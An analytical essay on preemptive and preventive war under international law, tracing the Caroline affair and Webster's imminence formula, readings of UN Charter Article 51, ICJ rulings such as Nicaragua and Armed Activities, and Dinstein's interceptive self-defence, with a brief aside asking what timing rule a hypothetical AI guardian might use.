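# Preventive War, Preemptive War and the Imminence Standard

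## What preemptive and preventive war mean, and the law they fall under

A preemptive war is one that a state starts because it believes an enemy is about to attack. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears an attack further in the future, perhaps years away, and would rather fight now than later. International law forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the permission of the United Nations Security Council. Governments and lawyers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about how early self-defence may begin. The usual answer is that the attack must be close, a requirement called imminence, but lawyers disagree about whether closeness is only a matter of time.

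### Three cases

Suppose satellite images show crews fuelling a hostile neighbour's missiles on their launch pads. The neighbour has threatened war all week, and the defending state thinks it has a few hours before they launch. Call this the case of the fuelled missiles.

Now suppose that a hostile state is building a nuclear weapons plant, the "closing site", inside a mountain. Bombs can reach it today, but in about a month the builders will finish the last tunnel under more rock than any bomb can penetrate. After that, no outsider will be able to stop the work by force. The plant has produced no weapon yet, and nobody knows of any plan to use one.

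The last hypothetical case, the five-year bomb, involves a hostile state with good physicists, some uranium and a long record of threats. Intelligence analysts think it may have a nuclear bomb in five years. It may also run out of money, change its government or fail to build one.

A state uses defensive force in the ordinary sense if it waits until an enemy's missiles land and then hits back. It uses preemptive force if it strikes first against an attack it believes to be imminent, for example by bombing the launch pads while crews are still fuelling the missiles. It uses preventive force if it strikes first against a danger that may develop later, when no attack is imminent, for example by bombing laboratories that might produce a bomb in five years.

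The closing site is harder to classify. *Striking First*, a 2006 monograph from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguishes the two kinds of attack by motive. A state that preempts wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that wages preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later, often because the balance of forces is shifting against it. When the feared attack is far off, the defender can usually wait and preempt later if things get worse. The closing site removes that option, so the defender must decide urgently even though the danger is distant. Israel's leaders saw Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility this way before they bombed it in 1981, and American leaders faced something similar in 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba.

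*Striking First* concludes that the right label for such cases may be hard to find and may not be very important. That is reasonable for a strategist, but the label matters a good deal to a lawyer, because some lawyers hold that an attack is imminent when the defender's last opportunity to stop it is about to close. Under this last-chance test, the threat from the closing site might qualify as imminent even if any actual attack is years away. If imminence instead depends on how soon the attack will come, bombing the site is preventive.

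Clear cases of preemptive war are very rare. Nearly everyone cites the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel destroyed Arab air forces to head off an assault it expected, but some writers call even that war preventive. Preventive wars are more common. In 1914, German leaders thought a major European war was inevitable and expected industrial growth to make Russia too strong to beat, so they thought it better to fight at once than a few years later. They overestimated how fast Russia was growing. In both kinds of war, the attacker must be trying to forestall an attack on itself or on someone it protects, so aggression that is merely well timed counts as neither.

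The two cases also differ in their evidence. Fuelled missiles already exist, and satellites can count them, but it is hard to tell whether the state intends to fire them, since the crews may be running a drill or bluffing. With the five-year bomb, analysts have to forecast the weapon itself. Beliefs about what the hostile state would do with it tend to come from general ideas about how such regimes or leaders behave, because there is seldom a plan for a war that far ahead that spies could steal.

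An AI guardian, a hypothetical and very capable AI system with limited authority to prevent catastrophes, would also act on forecasts. Some forecasts would concern events that are unlikely but have enormous expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The guardian would need a rule for how early it may act, and the standards that states have disputed for their own use of force are candidates.

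### How governments and scholars swap the words

The meaning of "preemptive" in a speech depends on the speaker. In 2002, President George W. Bush's administration stretched the word to cover strikes on gathering threats, such as a hostile state's weapons programme, even when no attack was yet being prepared. The US and British governments then described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption. By the older definitions it was preventive, since Iraq did not appear poised to attack anyone.

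Official dictionaries can also define preemption too narrowly for most analysis, according to *Striking First*. *Striking First* quotes the US Defense Department's definition of a preemptive attack, which requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Suppose the defender in the case of the fuelled missiles thinks a launch is eighty per cent likely. Bombing the pads would then fall outside the department's definition, although the motive is exactly the one that makes an attack preemptive. It seems right to separate what preemption is from how sure a state must be before the law allows it.

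Legal writers use their own terms for force in advance of an attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, identifies three: anticipatory, pre-emptive and preventive self-defence. *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, uses "pre-emptive war" to mean striking because both sides expect a war and the first blow brings an advantage, which it considers unlawful. It reserves "anticipatory" self-defence for the lawful case, in which the other side has readied its forces for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. Chatham House classes Israel's first strike of 1967 as lawful anticipatory self-defence, though another literature treats it as the standard example of preemption.

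"Anticipatory" is also ambiguous. *Striking First* uses "anticipatory attack" for both preemption and prevention. Anticipatory self-defence is the much narrower legal claim that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack before the attack begins. This covers a strike on missiles fuelled for launch, at least if the defender has read the signs correctly. It does not cover a strike to stop a rival from building a bomb in five years' time, unless the definition of "imminent" changes.

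### The rules on resorting to force

The basic prohibition on the use of force is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. It forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter also requires states to settle their disputes peacefully, by means such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration and courts.

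Article 51, the exception that governments invoke most, preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means other states coming to the aid of the state under attack. A state that uses the right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Whether the words "if an armed attack occurs" rule out force before the attack is disputed.

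The Charter does not define an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, partly defined the term in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over American support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government and other actions. The Court held that an armed attack is one of the gravest forms of the use of force. Regular troops can commit one by crossing a border, and so can armed bands that a state sends abroad, if the scale and effects of their actions are comparable. A mere frontier incident does not qualify, nor does giving rebels weapons or supplies, although that may break other rules. Neither party had relied on a right to act against an imminent attack, and the Court expressly gave no view on whether such a right exists.

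The case also involved customary international law, which states create by acting in the belief that the law requires or permits what they do. A reservation by the United States kept the International Court of Justice from applying the Charter directly, and American lawyers argued that no separate customary rules on force were left for it to apply. The Court disagreed. It held that customary law continues to exist alongside the Charter and that the two are not identical in every detail.

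The judges held that a customary rule against force can exist even though states break it fairly often. It is enough that states generally comply and treat departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. A government that uses force and then claims an exception strengthens the rule, whether or not the claim is valid. Anyone reading the historical record therefore has to look at what governments said about an early strike and how other governments replied, as well as at who attacked whom.

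Customary law sets two limits on self-defence. Necessity requires that no reasonable alternative to force be available. With the fuelled missiles, the only alternative may be a telephone call. With the five-year bomb, there is time for inspections, sanctions, negotiation and deterrence, and the defender would have to explain why none of these is a reasonable alternative. Proportionality requires that defensive force not exceed what is needed to meet the attack. Destroying the missiles on their pads may be proportionate, but conquering the neighbour's capital would be much harder to justify. Proportionality is harder to judge when no attack has happened yet, because the defender must fit its response to its own estimate of the attack.

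The Court applied the same two limits in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The United Nations' summary of the opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), also states that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. An ultimatum to bomb the closing site unless work stops is therefore illegal if the bombing would be.

The UN Charter does not mention imminence. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence base the requirement on customary international law. They usually quote the Caroline test, in which the American statesman Daniel Webster required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

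The other lawful basis for force is authorization by the Security Council, and the United Nations Charter is far less strict about its timing. Article 39 lets the Council act on any "threat to the peace", so it does not have to wait until an attack has happened or is imminent. The Council can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations, and can use armed force under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. The Charter describes what the Council may do as "preventive or enforcement action". In principle, the Council could approve a strike on the closing site whatever the limits on a state acting alone.

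Security Council authorisation is hard to get because a decision to use force needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In 1990 the Council authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but Iraq had already invaded. *Striking First* considers authorisation for preemptive or preventive attacks highly unlikely.

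### The separate law on conduct in war

All of these rules concern the decision to use force and belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on resort to war. Once fighting starts, a second body of law, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight. It forbids, for instance, attacks on civilians and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering.

The two bodies of law work independently. Humanitarian law binds both sides equally, whoever started the war and whoever had the better reason. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, an explainer from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that it is often hard to establish which state broke the Charter, and that each side will claim to be the victim of aggression. If protecting prisoners and civilians depended on settling that argument, their protection would stall. Victims also need protection whichever side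 they are on.

If the Security Council authorises a strike on the closing site and the attacker deliberately bombs the town where the workers' families live, the resort to force is lawful but the attack on the town is still a violation. If a state acting alone bombs the laboratories of the five-year bomb at night, with great precision, and kills nobody, it complies with the law on conduct, but that does not settle whether it was entitled to strike.

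Both bodies of law have a test called "proportionality", which causes a good deal of confusion. The tests are different, and a campaign can pass one and fail the other. In the law on resort to force, the test compares the whole defensive response with what is needed to stop the attack. In the law on conduct, it compares the civilian harm expected from a particular attack with the military advantage expected from it.

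A lawful war must satisfy both the law on resorting to force and the law on conduct in war. The International Court of Justice had difficulty applying both in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations summary, the judges held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law on conduct, but said they could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, and the Court's president broke the tie.

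## The Caroline test

The Caroline test takes its name from an American steamboat that a British-Canadian force destroyed on the Niagara River in 1837. Its wording comes from a letter that Daniel Webster wrote more than three years later as US Secretary of State. Webster was arguing the American side of a dispute with Britain, which partly explains the severity of his language.

### The raid of 29 December 1837

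In late 1837 rebels rose against British rule in Canada. After a defeat near Toronto, their leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, fled to Buffalo, New York, where he was welcomed as a hero and promised each American recruit 300 acres and 100 silver dollars. With more than 500 men he occupied Navy Island, British territory in the Niagara River, and set up a provisional government. His men fired cannon at the Canadian shore. The shots put holes in a few houses and killed a horse, according to Occelli's *Sinking the Caroline* (2003), which argues against treating Webster's letter as law.

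The United States was officially neutral. President Martin Van Buren told his officials to enforce the neutrality laws, but many people along the border favoured the rebels, and the federal marshal for northern New York reported that only an armed force could stop supplies from reaching the island.

The rebels hired the Caroline, a privately owned forty-five-ton steamer, to carry men and arms across the river. Colonel Allan MacNab, who commanded the local British forces, watched her trips on 29 December and decided to destroy her. According to Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* (1999), he planned to attack her at Navy Island, in British waters, but by nightfall she had returned to Fort Schlosser on the American bank. MacNab ordered the attack anyway. Besides the crew, twenty-three Americans who had found no beds in town were aboard. Around midnight a party crossed in small boats, boarded the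 steamer after a brief struggle, set her on fire and sent her down the current over Niagara Falls.

An American named Amos Durfee died in the raid. Kearley counts two deaths, and some older accounts add a cabin boy called Little Billy. In a review of *Destroying the Caroline*, a 2018 history by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, James Green treats only Durfee's death as established.

### The letters

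The American government demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, answered in February 1838 that "self-defense and self-preservation" had made the attack necessary. The British government's law officers reached a similar view that month, in an opinion quoted in *Neutrality and Its Limits*, a chapter of Forcese's book. Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, replied that the British forces had faced no imminent danger and so could not plead self-defence. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, took more than three years to answer him.

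The quarrel had cooled when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, in November 1840 and put him on trial for murder and arson. He was rumoured to have boasted of killing Durfee. Britain said the raid was an official act for which no individual could stand trial. The federal government agreed, but it had no power to make New York release him. In the autumn of 1841 General Winfield Scott put the chance of war with Britain at fifty per cent. Waxman (2018) notes in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that this figure may be much too high. A jury acquitted McLeod after his witnesses placed him well away from the river that night. Dannenbaum (2019) cites the lawyer Michael Wood, who thinks international lawyers might never have heard of the Caroline without McLeod.

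Webster inherited the affair when he took office, and his letter to Fox of 24 April 1841 put the burden of proof on Britain. Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its men, even if they had a right to enter American territory at all, "did nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster did not believe that Britain could show either.

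Fox never replied. In 1842 Britain sent a special envoy, Lord Ashburton, to settle this dispute and several others, including the Canadian boundary. Ashburton was a partner in Baring Brothers, a bank that had once paid Webster for advice, and the two men got on well. On 27 July Webster sent Ashburton an extract from his letter to Fox.

Ashburton answered the next day. He agreed that states must respect each other's territory, but held that a "strong, overpowering necessity" could suspend this duty for the shortest possible time and within the narrowest limits. He repeated Webster's formula and argued that the raid met it. He wrote that the justifying facts applied to the Caroline "in as high a degree as they ever were" to any similar case in history. He also assured Webster that the officers had intended no disrespect to the United States, offered something close to an apology, and hoped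 that the ill feeling could be "buried in oblivion". On 6 August Webster wrote that his government would not press the matter further, since the two men agreed on the principles. They never agreed on whether the raid had complied with them.

Occelli doubts that Webster and Ashburton agreed on the principles either. In her view, Ashburton was making a diplomatic concession. Webster needed something to show an angry public, Ashburton needed to avoid admitting guilt, and neither wanted to risk a war over definitions. She may be right about their motives, but political motives don't by themselves discredit the agreement. Green, in *Docking the Caroline* (2006), points out that states always have political motives for the legal positions they take, so if such motives disqualified a legal claim, there would be no customary law.

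### Webster's clauses and the raid

People at the time disagreed about the raid, often along national lines, and scholars still do. In *The Merits of the Case*, another chapter of his book, Forcese quotes a late twentieth-century historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements. Forcese himself finds little fault with the raid by Webster's standard. The judgment depends largely on how one reads each clause of that standard.

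The need for force must be **instant**, meaning that it exists now. This rules out both striking the five-year bomb and punishing an enemy for an attack that has ended. At midnight the Caroline was docked with people asleep on board, and nothing further would happen before morning. Considering only that night, the need was not instant. But the rebels had been on British soil for weeks, they had shelled the mainland, and more men and weapons kept arriving. Forcese therefore sees the raid as an effort to weaken an attack already in progress, and on that view the need had been instant for some time.

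The danger must be **overwhelming**, meaning grave enough to compel the state to act. A nuisance or a minor border incident does not qualify. The death of a horse would not meet this standard, but a growing private army with artillery, camped on British territory in the middle of a rebellion, comes much closer. Webster did not specify how grave the danger must be.

The requirement that necessity leave "no choice of means" rules out force if a milder measure would work. Webster wrote that Britain had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the steamer would not have been enough. He also noted that American law already punished the rebels' helpers severely, which implied that Britain should have left the matter to American officials.

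Britain can argue convincingly that relying on American officials was not an alternative, since the federal marshal himself had said that they could not stop the traffic. *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), which Thomas Oakley wrote while he was a US Army lawyer teaching at West Point, also reports some evidence that the British asked the governor of New York for help and got none. Waiting is harder to dismiss. Forcese acknowledges that the militia could have attacked the Caroline on her next trip into Canadian waters, which would have avoided the legal question altogether. MacNab had planned to do just that a few hours earlier. Waiting would have let more men and supplies reach the island, and he might have missed his chance if the ship stayed out of Canadian waters. People can reasonably disagree about whether those risks left him "no choice".

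Taken literally, **"no moment for deliberation"** excludes any use of force that anyone had time to consider, and the raid fails the test. MacNab watched the ship, made a plan, changed it when she moved, and sent a flotilla across a river in the dark. The English jurist John Westlake, writing in 1894, accepted the rest of Webster's formula but thought this condition unnecessary where deliberation could only confirm that the act was right. With Westlake's amendment, the clause excludes force only when more thought or talking might change that conclusion. Whether the raid passes then depends on whether American help or a better moment was likely to come.

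Even a state that needs to use force must do **nothing unreasonable or excessive**, which means using only as much force as the need requires. Occupying Buffalo to stop one steamer would plainly have been excessive. Webster objected that the raiders attacked in darkness without trying to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that they burned the vessel and sent her over the falls without making sure she was empty. In their favor, the raiders destroyed only the ship that was supplying the island, and then they left. Britain had used far more force in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet from Napoleon.

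Forcese, in *The Law of the Day*, sorts these phrases under the headings modern lawyers use. "Overwhelming" and "no choice of means" go under necessity, "nothing unreasonable or excessive" under proportionality, and "no moment for deliberation" under imminence. The grouping is convenient, but Webster did not make it himself.

Lawyers now cite the Caroline mostly in arguments about striking before an attack, but its facts fit those arguments poorly. Navy Island was British, so the invasion had already happened by the time of the raid. Some writers have assumed that the island was American, which would make it a base for a coming invasion. Waxman admits he mistakenly treated the raid as a clear case of anticipation, and calls Forcese "altogether correct" on the point. Green thinks there is still a partial case for seeing the raid as anticipatory, since one supply run had finished and the next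 had not begun, but he finds it less persuasive than he once did.

### How a letter became a legal standard

Kearley traced Webster's sentence through the treatises and found that for most of the nineteenth century no writer presented it as a general rule about when a state may defend itself. Robert Phillimore, who in 1854 seems to have been the first treatise writer to discuss the incident, thought that self-preservation fully vindicated Britain if its version of the facts was right. American writers such as Henry Halleck and Theodore Woolsey quoted Webster in their chapters on neutral states, while British writers discussed the case under self-preservation.

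Governments made little use of the Caroline test either. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after the assassination of an Italian, a response that was excessive by any reasonable reading of Webster. Green recounts that the international body handling the dispute nevertheless held the occupation lawful and did not consider proportionality.

In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings published an article calling the Caroline the *locus classicus*, or standard authority, of the law of self-defence. He wrote that the case had turned self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine. Kearley argues that Jennings was writing only about intervention in another state's territory and used "self-defence" as shorthand for self-defence as a ground for intervening. Later scholars repeated his description of the case without that context. By 1992 the standard English treatise,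 *Oppenheim's International Law*, which Jennings co-edited, was treating the Caroline as a statement of the basic elements of self-defence.

The international tribunal at Nuremberg gave Webster's formula judicial authority in 1946, when it tried the surviving German leaders. Germany had invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, and the defendants argued that the aim was to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal quoted the formula as the condition for "preventive action in foreign territory", though force that met this condition would usually be called preemptive. It then examined what German commanders had written at the time. The judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, cites an October 1939 memorandum by Admiral Erich Raeder on gaining bases in Norway that did not mention forestalling anyone. In March 1940 General Alfred Jodl noted in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an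 excuse". Later that month an admiral recorded that the naval staff did not take the prospect of a British landing seriously.

The Allies did have a plan. Captured documents indicated that they had settled on a version of it on 20 March and intended to send a convoy and mine Norwegian waters in early April, within days of the German invasion. According to PHDN's text of the judgment, the tribunal nevertheless found that Germany had invaded to gain bases against Britain and France, under plans prepared long before the Allied ones. An imminent attack therefore does not excuse a state that was acting for other reasons. The defendants also argued that Germany alone could judge whether preventive action was necessary. The judges replied that such claims must be open to investigation and adjudication "if international law is ever to be enforced", and concluded that the invasions of Norway and Denmark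 were acts of aggressive war.

The judgment shows that a court could treat Webster's words as law and apply them to a war between great powers. It is weaker authority for any particular clause, because on the tribunal's findings the German plea would have failed under almost any standard. The judges therefore never had to decide how instant the necessity must be, or how much deliberation would defeat the plea.

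### Objections to the test

In Webster's day a state needed no legal justification to go to war. Britain needed one for the raid because it was using force against a country with which it was at peace. Kearley concludes that the letter was never meant to govern the start of wars, though lawyers now mostly use it for that. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works on codifying the law, went further in 2001. It said that the case, which dated from a time when the law on force had a different basis, "really involved the plea of necessity", a separate excuse for breaking a rule.

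Webster's formula also did not describe what states did. Governments of the period claimed a loose right of self-preservation, and in 1817 the United States had twice sent forces into Spanish territory, to Amelia Island and to Florida, on grounds that could hardly have passed Webster's test.

These are good reasons to doubt that the letter stated or created a rule in 1842. Green replies that the formula's status today depends instead on whether states have adopted it since 1945. He concludes that the formula itself is not current customary law, although it did much to shape the modern requirements of necessity and proportionality.

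The raid was also aimed at private rebels and their American helpers. Webster insisted that the United States government had no part in their activities, and he demanded "a clear and absolute necessity" because Britain had used force inside a country at peace. Kearley thinks this strict standard was specific to that situation. He argues that applying it to all self-defence could produce absurd results. For example, a country whose uninhabited territory was invaded might have to prove an overwhelming danger before it could fight back. Green considers Kearley's reading too confident a guess about Webster's intentions.

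Kearley's example is a convincing reason not to apply the formula to a state that is already under attack, but a weaker reason not to apply it to first strikes. A strict test protects states that have attacked nobody, as Webster wanted it to protect the United States. That protection still matters in the case of the fuelled missiles. The hostile neighbour looks much guiltier than the United States did in 1837, which seems to justify a lower bar, but the defender may have misread a drill and be about to bomb a state that has not attacked anyone.

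The objection from literal reading is the hardest to answer. Almost every planned military operation leaves its planners a moment to deliberate. Even with the fuelled missiles, somebody has to study the satellite images, choose the aircraft and obtain an order. Occelli argues that after a terrorist attack, a government needs time to find out who was responsible, where they are and whether a state helped them. By the time it knows, the emergency that Webster required has passed, even if the group is planning more attacks. She also observes that scholars who cite the formula tend to apply only its requirements of necessity and proportionality and to ignore its strict imminence. It is hard to insist on the exact words of a test when its own supporters do not apply it as written. Westlake's amendment removes much of the difficulty, but accepting it means admitting that Webster overstated the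 rule.

### Necessity or imminence?

One reply to the literal objection is that readers have fixed on the wrong word. What Webster required to be instant and overwhelming was the necessity of self-defence, and he did not mention an imminent attack in that sentence. Oakley builds on this. In his reading the test is one of necessity, and the closeness of the attack is only one factor in judging it. He restates the test as three conditions:

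- A state or group must threaten or commit an armed attack, or something equivalent to one.
- Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable.
- Competent intelligence must indicate that an armed response is required now to protect national security interests.

Oakley complains that the imminence standard is both too broad and too narrow. A border skirmish may be imminent without justifying a military response, while a distant danger may require action now if it will soon be too late to act. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), he applies Webster's conditions to a state that is building weapons fast enough to become practically immune from attack. The closing site is such a case, and on his account bombing it might be lawful even with no attack in sight. His argument thus derives a version of the last-chance test from Webster's conditions.

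He takes seriously the worry that dropping the imminence requirement would lead to more wars. He answers that a government willing to invent a necessity would be just as willing to invent an imminent attack, and that states must in any case report their use of self-defence to the Security Council.

Oakley is right about the grammar, but his third condition brings in "national security interests", which is far broader than anything in Webster's formula. He derives it from Webster's remark that self-defence is necessary for the "preservation" of nations, and he concedes that the concept of preservation had no limits at the time. Jennings had praised the Caroline correspondence for separating self-defence from that idea. If a threat to national security interests is enough, Webster's formula would allow much of what the old doctrine allowed.

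The Norway judgment also fits badly with a test in which imminence is optional. The tribunal said that the German plans were made, at most, to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", not to forestall an imminent landing, and it treated that as no defence. Under Oakley's test, a German lawyer could have argued that Germany's chance to act was running out, because British troops would be very hard to remove once they held the Norwegian ports. The comparison is imperfect, since the judges found that Germany had other motives, but they evidently thought that the remoteness of the danger counted heavily against the plea.

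Oakley's conditions are also hard to apply in practice, as his own example shows. In February 2018 John Bolton, soon to be US National Security Advisor, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a strike on North Korea would pass Webster's test. Oakley disagrees. He thinks Bolton was right to ask about necessity but confused a threat that might become imminent later with a need to act at once. He points out that diplomacy went on to produce high-level talks, so the case "in hindsight proves a lack of necessity". But a government deciding in February whether to strike would have had to predict whether talks would succeed, and a pessimist could have met all three of Oakley's conditions in good faith. Whether North Korea was about to attack would have been a narrower question that depended much less on a forecast about diplomacy.

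## Whether the UN Charter allows force before an attack occurs

Webster's formula matters today only if a state may use force before an attack occurs. The strict reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter is that the words "if an armed attack occurs" ended any earlier right to strike first. The wider reading is that the earlier right survived, so a state may still use force against an imminent attack.

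Under both the strict and the wider reading of the Charter, a state may not bomb laboratories developing a bomb that is still five years away, since no attack has occurred and none is imminent. If an enemy has fuelled its missiles, the strict reading means the defender must wait for the launch, while the wider reading allows it to bomb the launch pads if it has good evidence that the launch is coming.

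### The strict reading

On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state acting without the Security Council may use force against another state only if an armed attack occurs. Article 2(4) otherwise forbids it. An attack that a government merely expects has not occurred, so a state that strikes first breaks the Charter, even if it is right about the enemy's plans. The jurist Josef Kunz took this view in 1947, writing that an "imminent" attack "does not suffice" (quoted in Lubell 2014, *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*).

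The Charter's text alone favors the strict reading, which allows self-defense only if an armed attack occurs. "If" does not always mean "only if", but here the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" limits an exception to a general ban on force, and whatever the exception leaves out stays forbidden. It is also hard to see why the drafters would have mentioned an armed attack if states could strike before one anyway.

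Strict readers also appeal to the Charter's purpose, which was to take decisions about war away from individual governments. Outsiders can usually confirm that an attack has happened, but they have much more trouble checking a government's belief that one is coming. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* points out, however, that force must still be necessary after an attack, so the victim also has to predict that the attacker can and will strike again. The chapter accepts that this prediction is easier because the attacker has already shown its intent.

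Another objection is that the Security Council was supposed to protect states in return for their restraint, but vetoes have often stopped it from doing so. This argument goes too far, because if the Council's failures released states from the limits on self-defence, they would presumably also release them from the ban on force.

The remaining premise is that lawyers should read exceptions to so basic a rule narrowly. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, in *Computer Network Attacks and Self-Defense*, calls the choice of "armed attack" deliberately restrictive. The drafters used looser terms for the Security Council, which may act on a "threat to the peace" or an act of "aggression", and gave individual states a narrower trigger. However, Article 51 opens with "Nothing in the present Charter shall impair", wording drafters usually use to protect an existing right, and lawyers tend to read such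 clauses broadly.

### The wider reading

Those who read Article 51 more broadly rely on the word "inherent". They argue that an inherent right of self-defence existed before the Charter and keeps its earlier scope if nothing in the Charter impairs it. The British lawyer Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that this scope included force against an imminent danger, so Article 51 did not remove the right to use it.

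The old right of self-defense, as governments used it in Webster's day, included the loose claim of self-preservation. Nobody who reads the Charter as allowing force before an attack wants to restore all of that. They therefore have to explain why the right to meet an imminent attack survived and the rest did not, and they can't do so by pointing to the word "inherent" in Article 51.

The drafting history lends some support to the view that the Charter allows force before an attack occurs. The great powers' 1944 proposals for the Charter had no article on self-defence. The San Francisco conference added one in 1945, largely because Latin American governments feared that a Security Council veto would paralyse their regional defence arrangements. Minutes published by the US State Department record American officials discussing a draft in which one sentence recognised a state's "inherent right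 to take measures of self-defense" if the Council failed to prevent aggression. The phrase "armed attack" appeared only in the next sentence, which dealt with regional arrangements. That suggests the drafters were thinking about when allies could act without the Council, and did not plan to narrow each state's own right. A conference committee also recorded that the use of arms in legitimate self-defence remained "admitted and unimpaired".

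Later that month, though, the American delegate Harold Stassen told colleagues that the restriction to armed attack was intentional. When one asked what the United States could do if a hostile fleet had set out against an American republic but had not yet attacked, Stassen answered that the United States could not attack the fleet under this provision, but could send its own fleet and be ready. A private conversation within one delegation does not bind other states, but it is strong evidence that at least one delegate in San Francisco meant to rule out striking first.

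The most persuasive premise of the wider reading is that requiring a state to wait until it is attacked would be absurd. Justice, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, quotes a treatise on self-defence as saying that "No state can be expected to await an initial attack". The reason given in the treatise is that modern weapons may destroy a state's ability to resist, and so endanger its existence. If a hostile neighbour has nuclear missiles, a state that must wait for them to land may be unable to defend itself at all.

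A strict reader of the Charter can answer that a state can survive most first attacks. It can put its forces on alert, move its aircraft, evacuate people and call the Security Council. For the rare attack that would destroy a country, the strict reader may prefer to keep the rule and excuse the breach, much as a court might convict a starving man of theft but not punish him. This position is respectable, but it requires a government to break the law when it most needs guidance. The argument that the strict reading is absurd seems to me to succeed for attacks that are both devastating and nearly certain, but it is much weaker when a government expects an ordinary border offensive.

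### What the International Court of Justice has said

The International Court of Justice has had several opportunities to choose between the readings but has not done so. Its 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case partly supports each side. In paragraph 176, the judges wrote that Article 51 makes sense only if a "natural" or "inherent" right of self-defence exists in customary law, which is Bowett's starting point. They added that the Charter had confirmed and influenced the present content of that right, so a lawyer cannot determine its scope from older practice alone.

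In paragraph 194 of its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice declined to give a view on imminent attacks. Those who read the Charter strictly rely instead on paragraph 195, which makes individual self-defence "subject to the State concerned having been the victim of an armed attack". Paragraph 232 similarly says that collective self-defence "presupposes that an armed attack has occurred". Read alone, these passages would rule out force before an attack, but it would be odd if the court had decided in paragraph 195 a question it had declined to address one paragraph earlier.

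The 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, as summarized by the United Nations, also left the question open. The judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, and they did not say whether such a case could arise before an attack. A government that cites the opinion to defend a first strike must therefore assume that self-defence can begin before an attack, which is the point in dispute.

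In 2005 the Court decided *Armed Activities*, a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Uganda. Ugandan troops had taken the Congolese town of Beni on 7 August 1998 and reached Kisangani, far from the border, by 1 September. Uganda said it was defending itself against rebels who raided its territory from the Congo. Because Uganda insisted that it was responding to attacks that had already happened, the judges again gave no view on imminent attacks (paragraph 143).

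The judges then examined a Ugandan High Command document that listed five aims, including stopping Sudan from using Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda. Only one aim concerned a response to past acts. The judges called the security needs in the document "essentially preventative", and in paragraph 148 they held that Article 51 does not allow force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond its strict confines. They wrote that a state with such worries has other means, above all recourse to the Security Council.

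The judgment comes close to ruling out preventive force. A government that bombs laboratories five years away from producing a bomb is protecting a perceived security interest, much as Uganda was. The judgment gives less guidance on striking fuelled missiles, where the defender fears a particular attack.

Uganda's evidence was also inadequate. It had accused Sudan of bombing its troops and sending a brigade to fight them. Several of these claims rested solely on an undated, unsigned report by Uganda's own military intelligence, which the judges refused to rely on. They accepted that rebels had carried out a series of deadly raids, but found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved. A state that strikes first on secret intelligence would face the same problem in court, without any earlier raids to cite.

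### Interceptive self-defence

Dinstein agrees with strict readers that self-defence requires an armed attack, but he argues that an attack can begin before anyone fires. If troops cross a border into a remote region and dig in unnoticed, they have committed an armed attack, even if the defender fires first when it tries to remove them. His example is the movement of Pakistani troops into Indian Kashmir in 1999.

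Yoram Dinstein argues that an attack can be under way before the attacker has crossed any border. Had American planes shot down the Japanese aircraft flying towards Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, he writes, Japan would still have been responsible for the attack. He calls this use of force interceptive self-defence. In his view, the defender does not need a right of anticipatory self-defence because the attack has already started.

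The same reasoning can apply to the fleet that carried the aircraft. It left Japan on 26 November with orders to turn back if talks in Washington succeeded, and received the final order to attack on 2 December. For Dinstein the central issue is "whether the die has been cast". By 6 December it had been, so if American ships had met the fleet that day and sunk the carriers, that would have been interception. An American admiral watching the carriers on 28 November would have seen the same fleet sailing towards its target, but Tokyo could still have called it home then, so the answer for that day is much less clear.

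Stassen would not have used force on either date. The example therefore shows how far Dinstein's view is from that of at least one of the Charter's negotiators, even though Dinstein presents it as an application of the Charter.

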